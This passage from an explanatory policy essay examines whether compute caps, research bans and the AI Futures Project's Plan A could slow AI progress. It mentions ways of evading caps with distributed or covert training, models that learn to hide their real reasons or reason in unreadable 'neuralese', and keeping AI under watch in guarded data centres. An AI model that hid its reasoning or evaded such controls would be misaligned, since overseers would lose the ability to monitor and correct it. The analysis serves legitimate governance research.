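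Developers can also improve a model that already exists. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. According to one estimate that Epoch AI lists, individual techniques for these stages have typically improved models as much as multiplying their training compute by 5 to 30 would. Scher and colleagues propose a separate cap on further training, set at a tenth of their main cap, which would limit these gains but not prevent them. Developers could still use up to 10^23 FLOP on a model that originally took 100 times as much to train, and the same allowance would produce larger gains as techniques improved. Nobody would review further training below 10^22 FLOP. Tightening these limits would also restrict ordinary businesses that adapt public models to their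 own work.

Distillation lets developers give a small model the benefits of a large training run that the cap would now forbid. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation mostly helps followers and does much less to advance the frontier, so its main effect under a worldwide cap would be to spread the abilities of the strongest existing models. That is tolerable if those models are safe, but the cap does little to contain them if they aren't. Aguirre's rule, which adds the teacher's compute to the student's total, would close this loophole in principle, but inspectors would struggle to apply it because developers often don't reveal whether a model learned from another one.

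Developers could also evade a compute cap by spreading training over many sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP would still break the law if a hundred small clusters shared the work, but inspectors looking for large clusters might miss it. The method is improving, and Barnett cites a model with 72 billion weights that independent participants trained together over the internet. Scher and colleagues define a cluster by its memory and connection speed as well as its number of chips, partly to make such runs harder. Barnett suggests that governments could tighten the memory limit, shrink the permitted cluster, or ask internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for signs of a shared run. Most of these steps would increase surveillance of people who have nothing to do with advanced AI, and a capable state might still evade them.

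The least predictable gap in a compute cap would come from a new approach to AI that needs little computation. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly in their draft agreement so that researchers can't escape the rules by abandoning today's methods, but a broad definition doesn't help inspectors find the work. If a dangerous system could be built on a few ordinary computers, inspectors could no longer tell it from harmless software by the amount of compute it used. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust to such a discovery.

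### Losses that governments couldn't reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each would be. Some are political, such as growing dependence on AI or the influence of AI companies, and others concern chips, training methods or the models themselves. Five get the worst rating, "almost impossible" to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
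- new paradigms and greater use of inference
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can keep itself running without human help

Algorithmic progress is on the list because a government can't make researchers forget a method. Barnett rates losing track of chips as difficult, rather than nearly impossible, to reverse. A state that had hidden its chips could still declare them.

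The limit applies to developing a catastrophically dangerous model because nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. The weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so policing inference might mean monitoring clusters too small to fall under a training cap. A model also counts as catastrophically dangerous if it couldn't cause a catastrophe itself but could do enough AI research to help build one that could.

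Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Without such restrictions, better methods would let developers build dangerous models under the cap or on clusters too small to monitor, and advances in distributed training would make those clusters more useful. Barnett doesn't settle how broad the restrictions should be.

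Barnett's figure of "a few months" is much shorter than any of the times in the worked example. Even at 60× a year, methods improve by a factor of only about 2.8 in three months, far too little to use up a margin of 1,000. His figure makes sense as a precaution if the true margin is small or if nobody can tell how large it is. He argues that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and so should act early. A government that was confident of a large margin could rely on a cap alone for a year or more, but it's unclear what would justify that confidence.

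Barnett works at MIRI and helped write Scher and colleagues' draft, so his paper isn't independent support for their plan. But the case for some control of algorithms doesn't depend on the highest estimates. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a cap loses two-thirds of its margin in the first year, and the loss would matter most in the decades-long halt Scher and colleagues envision.

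## Whether a compute cap also slows algorithm research

The rates in the worked example come from a period when AI companies had more computing power for experiments each year, and a cap might change that. Researchers find better methods largely by training models in different ways and comparing the results. If the useful experiments are large, a cap would slow algorithmic progress too, but if small experiments are enough, methods would keep improving at about the same rate. With a margin of 1,000, a cap that halved the pace of research, from 3× to about 1.7× a year, would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3.

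Whether a compute cap slows algorithm research depends largely on which compute it limits. The proposed caps of 10^24 FLOP apply to each training run, so a laboratory could run a thousand experiments of 10^21 FLOP each without exceeding them. To slow research directly, a government would have to limit the total compute used for experiments.

### What 36 inventions cost in compute

The most direct evidence comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists 36 pre-training methods used in five models. Barnett started with two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described in detail how they built them. He then added three earlier models on which these two were based.

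For each method, Barnett read the paper that introduced it and, where the paper gave enough detail, estimated the total number of operations and the speed of the hardware. He got the total by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper, including versions trained only to test the effect of removing a part. The inventors of the Transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in all, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat all their experiments in a little over a day.

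Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations to develop. Many of these are quicker ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to show that the answer was still right. But the inventors sometimes needed many chips at once. The work on ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then found that a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a limit of eight H100s. Both limits are stricter than the thresholds at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring, which are 10^22 FLOP for training and 16 H100s for hardware. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He drew the same conclusion about American export controls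 on chips, because rival states probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

But the experiments are growing. Among methods that took substantial compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1×. If those trends continue to 2028, the median new method will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow research. It's unclear whether new methods need larger experiments, though, and Barnett suspects that researchers run larger ones at least partly because they have the chips.

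Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. Papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later, larger tests that lead a company to adopt a method. He couldn't include secret methods from companies such as OpenAI, and he didn't study the later stages of training, which have driven much of the recent progress. His figures could therefore understate how much compute research needs. On the other hand, he measured the compute that researchers used when they had plenty of it, which may be much more than they needed. Under a cap, they would stop unpromising experiments sooner, run their chips for longer and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

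### Counting inventions or weighing them

A count of inventions treats them all equally, but some are worth much more than others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites Dario Amodei's remark that leading companies often find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes find one worth 2×, and once in a while find one worth 10×. It takes about 13 improvements of 1.2× to equal one of 10×. A cap that blocked half of all inventions could therefore stop nearly all progress or hardly any, depending on which half it blocked.

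Barnett left this weighting to future work. His data suggest that it might make a cap look even weaker, at least for the past. The Transformer is probably the most valuable method on his list, and it took relatively little compute to develop. Its inventors could easily have developed it under a cap set at GPT-2's training compute.

### Methods that pay off at scale

The case for a stronger effect rests on scale-dependent algorithms. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures how fast the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design that it replaced, grows with scale. In small models of both kinds, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, each design's error fell along a smooth curve as training compute C rose:

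error above the minimum = A × C^−α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's error falls faster, its advantage keeps growing:

compute saved by the Transformer ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the advantage. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage reaches 352× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they give for a typical notable model of 2023.

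The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Researchers had derived the old rule from small training runs, which is one reason it was wrong. The mistake wasted little compute at that size, but by 2023 correcting it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes only 2.6×. The total gain is about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

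If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485× to about 36,000×. The finding that two changes account for most of the progress is much more robust. It may even be too cautious, because the researchers treat mixture of experts, the design that lets DeepSeek-V3 use only part of its weights at a time, as a constant gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that put this gain at 7× and 20× and found that it grows with scale.

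Using an earlier version of the same results, the research organisation Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while training runs were growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, about 1.9× a year, a margin of 1,000 would last nearly 11 years. Even that rate depends almost entirely on the Transformer, so progress would be slower still without another invention of that size. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would work better than the usual 3× rate suggests, and that there is therefore less need to ban research.

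A cap could also keep researchers from noticing a good method, because one that looks unremarkable or even harmful in a small test might be very valuable in a run too large to be allowed. However, with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, researchers could still test a method with a million times the compute of Forethought's 10^18 FLOP example. They would miss only methods whose benefits appear above the cap, which would matter only if the cap ended or someone broke it.

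All this evidence concerns pre-training. Forethought thinks training with rewards probably depends on scale as well, because a small model rarely succeeds at a hard task and so has few successes to learn from. It calls the evidence suggestive at best.

Small experiments can clearly detect progress that comes from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. At 10^19 FLOP, which takes one H100 about seven hours, newer data gave a 12× gain and newer designs gave 3.7×. Runs this small miss much of the benefit of designs that depend on scale. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which can train on poor text without much harm. But a strict cap would keep models small, and the lower a government set it, the more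 valuable gains from data would be to developers under the cap.

### If research compute stopped growing

A freeze on all AI compute, for experiments as well as training, would have a larger effect. A rough estimate is that progress would continue at about a quarter of its former pace. Suppose that half of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute and half from better methods, and that half of the progress in methods depends on having more compute for experiments each year. A freeze then removes the first half of the growth and half of the second:

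½ × ½ = ¼

For example, if compute and methods each improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 9× a year. If freezing compute slows improvement in methods to about 1.7× a year, the same 9× gain takes four years. Assuming equal rates before the freeze is reasonable, since measured growth in compute and in methods is roughly similar, but the assumed slowdown in methods is little better than a guess.

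Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make a much stronger assumption. They treat experiment compute, E, as the only input to research, and describe the improvement of methods, A, with a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, methods improve at a rate proportional to the growth of E. If compute grows half as fast, the ability of AI systems also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues measure this ability by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete.

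Under this equation, a freeze doesn't slow research immediately, because laboratories keep the chips they have. Research slows as the easier ideas run out. If β is 1 and methods had been improving 3× a year, they would improve at 48% of the old rate after one year and 23% after three. If training compute were also frozen, and it had accounted for half of all progress, overall progress would be at 24% of its old pace after one year and 12% after three. The rough estimate of a quarter may be about right after one year but too high for a longer freeze.

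Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. They also checked part of the model against two families of open models and found that more training compute increased the length of tasks the models could complete at a fairly steady rate. That check doesn't test the assumption that research needs only experiment compute, and whether a cap slows algorithm research depends mostly on that assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone.

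### The effect of a tenfold cut

A cut in compute takes away chips that researchers already use, so it takes effect immediately. *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's list of open questions about its plan for a long slowdown, gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion would take 6 times as long with a tenth of the research compute (80% interval 3.5 to 8). Research compute here includes a company's experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, and the estimate assumes that the company cuts all three equally.

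*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* describes how a cut in compute affects progress. A model gains ability with each training operation, and it gains more per operation when the methods are better. If a company does a tenth of the training, its rate of progress immediately falls to a tenth. The rate then partly recovers as better methods increase the gain from each operation, and it settles at the rate at which methods improve. That rate is also lower than before, because the company can run fewer experiments.

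There is one more effect. To reach any given ability with less training, the company needs better methods than it would otherwise have needed, and those are harder to find. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor r, the slowdown N comes to:

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If ideas hardly get harder to find (β near 0), the slowdown is just r. If they get harder very quickly, it approaches the full factor of 10. The values in this table are illustrations and not the AI Futures Project's own settings:

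| Fall in research effort after a tenfold cut | Slowdown if β = 0.5 | Slowdown if β = 1 | Slowdown if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.4× | 4.5× | 5.8× |
| 4× | 5.4× | 6.3× | 7.4× |

Fairly ordinary assumptions therefore span almost all of the AI Futures Project's interval. Nobody has measured r in a laboratory that lost most of its chips. The group based its figure on a poll of AI researchers, and most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from disagreement about how fast methods are improving now. The model also treats all training as one continuous run. A company sometimes has to restart training from scratch, which would set it back more if it had fewer chips, so the true slowdown could be somewhat larger. If the cut came two years before AI took over coding, the slowdown would be about 5×.

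None of this shows how a cap on individual training runs would affect algorithm research. The AI Futures Project lists the effect of limiting only large experiments as a separate open question. If that effect is small, a government that wanted to slow research would need another measure, such as a limit on total compute.

### When AI systems do the research

These estimates matter most if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Companies could then have millions of capable AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued in 2025 that progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. The main objection is that the AI researchers would produce ideas faster than anyone could test them.

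Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this objection with a formula that economists use for inputs that can only partly replace each other. With today's compute, labour and pace all set to 1, and equal weights on the two inputs, one version is:

pace = (½ × compute^−0.2 + ½ × labour^−0.2)^−5

With unlimited labour, the second term vanishes and the pace reaches 2^5, or 32 times today's. Forethought gives a ceiling of about 30 times. That would be a real limit, but it offers little reassurance, because a year of progress at today's pace would then take about 12 days.

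The same formula suggests that limits on research compute would matter more as AI did more of the research. With today's labour, a tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 3.6. With unlimited labour, the same cut slows research by a factor of 10, lowering the ceiling from 32 times today's speed to 3.2 times. These figures depend heavily on the exponent of −0.2. If AI researchers could replace more experiments with reasoning, the ceiling would be higher and a compute cut would slow research less.

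Evidence from inside the companies is still thin. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey of staff about their use of AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that earlier research had shown that people judge the effects of using AI poorly. Even a good survey would be weak evidence about research under a cap, because the staff work at a company that is free to add chips.

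### A method that needs very little compute

People usually cite the human brain as evidence that some undiscovered method could need far less compute than today's. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's list estimated that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of one H100. At that rate, 25 years of experience takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the strictest proposed caps. Someone who could copy how the brain learns might therefore legally train a system with adult human abilities, then run many copies of it much faster than a person thinks.

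The calculation is weaker than it looks because estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously, and a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but finding out how to reproduce it could take far more compute than using the result. Today's researchers might need very large models to discover what their methods lack, in which case a limit on research compute could delay the discovery for a long time. Still, the Transformer came out of experiments on eight chips, which none of these proposals would have prevented.

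## How a restriction on algorithms would work

The Transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, so a government that wanted to hold back a similar invention would need a rule about methods. It could ban the research, ban its publication, or ban developers from using the result in a training run.

### Research, publication and use

A ban on research acts earliest, and if it works, there is no algorithm to leak or steal. But the experiments can be small enough to run on a single machine, so inspectors have to track people instead of chips.

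A ban on publication lets researchers make a discovery but confines it to the people who already know about it. Scher and colleagues point to two American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private company, produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets government agencies forbid inventors from publishing, or even using, inventions they have tried to patent.

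A ban on use forbids developers from training models with a method but allows anyone to know about it. For large runs this is the easiest ban to check, because inspectors would already be in the data centres and could read the training code. It is also the easiest to break quickly, because anyone with enough chips could start using the method as soon as they decided to ignore the rule.

A rule also has to define what it forbids, whichever stage it applies to. Officials could list forbidden methods, such as designs that let a model reason at length without writing anything down. They can apply a list fairly mechanically, but it covers only methods they already know about. They could instead forbid a purpose, such as making general-purpose AI more capable. This covers methods that nobody has invented yet, but somebody has to judge where a project is heading, which is technically and legally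 difficult. Or they could let developers use only methods that officials have examined and approved. Approval works best for training runs, because by then there is code to examine. It works badly for early research, since researchers often don't know what they will find.

The two most detailed proposals make nearly opposite choices. Scher and colleagues would ban certain research and its publication, and would require approval for methods used in medium-sized training runs. The AI Futures Project would let research continue, make nearly all of it public, and ban the use of methods that seem dangerous.

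### Article VIII of the draft treaty

Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft forbids a purpose. It restricts research that would bring the world materially closer to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it names four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its ability or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- training methods that would work outside monitored data centres, or that developers have designed to get around the compute thresholds
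- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions on chip research exist mainly to protect the inspections. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide. A new way of making chips could also create a supply outside the few factories that inspectors watch.

Researchers could keep building AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs, modelling the climate or controlling a robot for a specific task, as long as the work didn't advance general ability. But the agreement could extend the ban to brain-inspired AI, or to the hand-written rules of early AI, if one of these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban must also cover better algorithms for inference, although the draft's definition of AI methods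 is narrower than that.

A Research Controls division, part of the agreement's technical body, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue if the home country monitored it and let the division review it, while prohibited research would have to stop. Every member country would send a representative to the division, which would also answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundaries of both classes as the field changed. These decisions would largely determine what the ban covers in practice, because the treaty uses imprecise words such as "significantly" and "dramatically".

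Countries also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply controlled tools or chips for it. Scher and colleagues made the list long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Under their wording, all three countries would be responsible. The ban on teaching might even apply to parts of an ordinary university course.

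### How inspectors would check a research ban

Article IX requires each country to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what the rules forbid, and punishes violations. The agency must also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. For example, a team working on new drugs might stumble on a better way to train AI in general, and it would need a lawful way to report it.

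American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or now worked close to it. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these people worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and secrecy clauses in their contracts would have no force.

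Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors have to follow. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the announcements and technical reports of six leading AI models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Two governments could plausibly interview 5,000 people. They would have much more trouble interviewing the roughly 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences, and couldn't interview the millions who know the basics. The checks would therefore work much better if progress depended on a small elite than if an outsider could make the next big discovery.

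Many of those 5,000 people would lose their jobs under the agreement, which would make them attractive recruits for a secret AI project outside the agreement's monitoring. Governments faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Offers to AI researchers might have to be far more expensive, given what companies now pay them.

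The list of approved methods can help inspectors enforce the restrictions on research without relying on people to be honest in interviews. If the code that developers submit for a medium-sized run contains an unfamiliar method, officials can refuse the run, and they have evidence that somebody did forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They suggest that countries could start by limiting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep a respectable job. Scientists have sometimes accepted such limits without any law. At a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. But they could continue the rest of their research, whereas Article VIII would end the main work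 of the leading AI companies.

### The design of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, is a year-by-year story about how governments should handle advanced AI. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. When the plan came out on 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted co-author Thomas Larsen as saying development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

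Like Scher and colleagues' treaty, the deal begins by finding the world's AI chips and moving them into monitored data centres. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). New training stops for about six months in 2029, then resumes under joint rules.

The AI Futures Project explains those rules in a supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*. AI companies keep their chips but put them in two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres may run only approved models. Research data centres handle all training and experiments, and house any AI systems that do AI research. Nearly everything in the research data centres is public, including code, experimental results and the reasoning that models write out. Anyone can buy computing time there and run experiments on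 the newest models, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

Model weights and some of the training data stay secret, and not even the companies' staff can look at them directly. To protect them further, the data centres are limited to sending out about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a description of a new method takes about a second to send, while the weights of today's largest public models, at about one terabyte, would take 12 days. Alexander says that stealing a model this way would take decades, but that would be true only of models several hundred times larger. For smaller models, the protection would come mostly from the public record of everything sent out.

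Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that companies may research new algorithms but must make them public. A group of countries called the Consortium, led by the United States and China, studies the published research and decides which methods are too dangerous to use. The two leading governments also limit how fast companies improve their methods overall. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who wrote about an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, each country regulates its own companies and the others verify that it does, with no single world regulator. A critical essay, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before a country resorts to destroying another's data centres.

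The Consortium also agrees on a schedule for what AI may be able to do and when. Alexander describes it as a moving ceiling that both countries raise together, at the same rate. They raise it fairly quickly in the early 2030s, then hold it in the middle of the decade at about the level of the most gifted humans. The plan is to spend up to ten years using AI of that level to solve alignment. The plan doesn't assume that these systems will be trustworthy. It relies mainly on keeping them inside guarded data centres, where other AI systems and people watch what they do.

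Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until the dangers had passed, even if that took decades. The AI Futures Project lets the ceiling rise because it doubts that any treaty would last that long. Alexander points out that the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project also calculates that a covert project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. A government that accepted this estimate would want to deal with the dangers within about a decade. A government that trusted inspectors to find nearly everything could wait longer.

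### Why the AI Futures Project prefers growth through compute

If AI ability is going to rise, Plan A favours raising it through larger training runs rather than better methods. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says the main reason is that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. A spy can memorise a new training method and leave with it, and no government can then take it back. Ten thousand additional chips in a monitored data centre don't help a covert project somewhere else.

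The AI Futures Project has roughly guessed how much progress in methods would reach covert projects under three levels of secrecy. Under total research transparency, two-thirds would leak. Progress that comes from very large training datasets mostly wouldn't leak, because the data wouldn't leave. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work behind a security barrier, and outsiders would see only reports that both governments had approved. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers couldn't leave or send out messages. The last column below shows what these guesses imply if legal developers improve their methods tenfold, assuming the leaked shares apply on a logarithmic scale.

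| Secrecy of research | Share of progress that leaks | Gain to a covert project from a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7× |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0× |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4× |

If legal developers used ten times as many chips instead, the covert project would gain nothing. The AI Futures Project says its members aren't security experts and would welcome better estimates. But compute would still have an advantage on this point even if leak rates were much lower, because the strictest option in the table requires locking researchers in.

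Plan A limits progress in methods because the AI Futures Project thinks it would be extremely difficult to protect algorithms from foreign spies. The plan's main defence against leaks is therefore to have fewer new algorithms to leak.

The other reason to grow through compute is that the resulting models may be easier to supervise. A company can reach a given level of ability with a very large model of a familiar kind, which writes out its reasoning in words, or with a smaller, more efficient one that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Forethought, which is otherwise critical of Plan A, agrees that the large model is probably safer and calls this advantage "a big deal".

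The argument depends on large models continuing to need written reasoning for hard problems. If larger models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down, some of the safety advantage disappears. The Consortium would then have to test how much each new model could do without writing. Forethought adds that people will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, so growth through compute only postpones that problem. The delay may still be useful if safer AI systems can help with that alignment work.

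Some improvements in methods spread less easily, and the AI Futures Project would steer companies towards them. Examples include large libraries of practice tasks, software written for one particular kind of chip, and scale-dependent algorithms, which give little benefit to anyone with few chips. Epoch AI's example of a scale-dependent algorithm is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where memory was seldom a problem, so it didn't look important. It became crucial as models grew. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range during training, sped up even the small models of 2016, so it would be just as useful to a covert project. Given a choice between the two kinds of method, the Consortium would prefer the kind that, like multi-query attention, mainly helps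 large models.

Even some people who like the rest of Plan A disagree with its choice to restrict algorithms while letting compute grow. Forethought leans towards holding the number of chips fixed and letting algorithms improve slowly, because Plan A's growing stock of chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario for months similarly proposed that governments tightly restrict the supply of chips and accept slower progress in algorithms. He thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project concedes that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than its own plan.

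### The case for making research public

The AI Futures Project worries about covert projects but supports publishing the methods because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than leaks. If research is secret, the only technical experts who know enough to advise governments on which methods to ban work for the companies that the rules would bind. Rival companies could check one another's claims, but they would share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. If the research is public, anyone can write a risk analysis or find mistakes in one.

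In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra supports this from her work at the evaluation organisation METR. METR had spent months preparing a public report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. To get information, it had to send the companies a questionnaire in which every question was obviously linked to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they didn't use such designs. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the description might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of.

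Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the evidence. When the group could finally talk to more people, those people raised many points it had missed. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owner if they know of any doors that might be unlocked.

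Cotra argues that open research would make it easier to work out what the rules should be, and then to check that companies follow them. For example, many companies say they don't want to put too much training pressure on a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its real reasons, but no one has defined "too much". If research were open, outside researchers could see what each company did and object at once, so regulators would have less need to foresee every loophole. The evidence comes from a single project, and a company might answer a government with legal powers more fully than it answered METR, but officials would still need to know which questions to ask.

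The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken the race between companies. A company that finds a better method now gains a lead over its rivals, but it would have much less reason to fund the search if they could read about the method immediately. This matters most for neuralese. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to try alternatives in case a competitor does first. If all research were public, a company would see any serious attempt by a competitor and would gain little from making its own. Under filtered transparency, a company could still hope for a private advantage, and might try to persuade officials that neuralese was harmless.

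A critic in the discussion of Plan A thinks openness would have the opposite effect. He argues that AI has advanced mostly because researchers shared their discoveries, as Google did when it published the Transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic later built on. He would make it a crime to share advanced methods with anyone who lacked a security clearance, and would have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe, though he was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce the harm. Another participant noted that both governments would still learn about any very efficient method under this scheme, and each could use it secretly.

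Openness probably lowers the reward for a discovery and also helps everyone build on it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. If the second effect is larger, Plan A would produce a steady supply of new methods and would depend heavily on its ban on using the dangerous ones.

Openness has other drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they couldn't keep the results private. They would also lose very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from leading companies and much of the American government. Cotra thinks the world will most likely end up with something weaker, based on independent auditors who work inside the companies.

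### One new method under three sets of rules

Suppose a small team invents a model design that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the training compute. If methods normally improve 3× a year, this is about two years of progress in a single step. The team's largest experiment used 10^21 FLOP.

Under a simple compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, nobody has broken a rule. The team can publish the design, and a company can use it in a legal run to produce a model that would previously have needed 10^25 FLOP. The dangerous system in the earlier example, which takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, would now need 100 times the cap instead of 1,000 times. Sixteen H100s, which needed about two years to produce a model as capable as one trained at the cap, can now do it in ten weeks. Officials could respond by lowering the cap to 10^23 FLOP, but this would not stop an owner who had hidden 16 chips.

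Article VIII would prohibit the project itself, since a tenfold saving surely counts as dramatic. If the team asked the Research Controls division for a ruling, the division would tell it to stop. If the team didn't ask, inspectors would get no automatic warning, because experiments of 10^21 FLOP are too small to need permission. They would have to learn about the work from an interview, an auditor or a colleague. A team that succeeded in secret couldn't publish the design, and inspectors would notice it in the code of any monitored run. The team could still use the design in runs just under 10^22 FLOP, and get models as good as those that once took nearly 10^23 FLOP. It could also use the design on hidden chips, but far fewer people would know the design than under a simple cap.

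Under Plan A, the team may test its design, and the whole world can read about it almost immediately. The Consortium can then ban the design or allow it only in smaller runs that keep the model below the ceiling. Smaller runs would save the company money but wouldn't give it a more capable model. A covert project can use the design straight away and isn't bound by the ceiling. If it had 1% of the compute a legal developer was using, the design would shrink the gap in effective compute from 100-fold to 10-fold.

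The leak would do less harm if the new design's advantage grew with compute. In the small experiments that Forethought cites, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6× to 28× when compute rose a hundredfold. If the new design followed the same pattern and cut compute needs tenfold at the legal developer's scale, it would cut the covert project's needs by a factor of only about 2.1, and the gap would still be about 47-fold.

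A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements of this kind, in designs that use far less compute than the leading models, have been rare. The commenter would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them, which it might do by letting anyone with money run experiments on the world's most advanced models.

The result also depends on what the design does to a model's reasoning, which a compute cap ignores completely.

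| New design | Compute cap of 10^24 FLOP | Article VIII and the approved list | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves compute, makes reasoning unreadable | Legal | Research prohibited | Research public, use probably banned |
| Saves compute, makes reasoning easier to follow | Legal | Research prohibited | Research public, use probably allowed below the ceiling |
| Saves no compute, makes reasoning unreadable | Legal | Research probably legal, but not approved for monitored runs | Research public, use probably banned |

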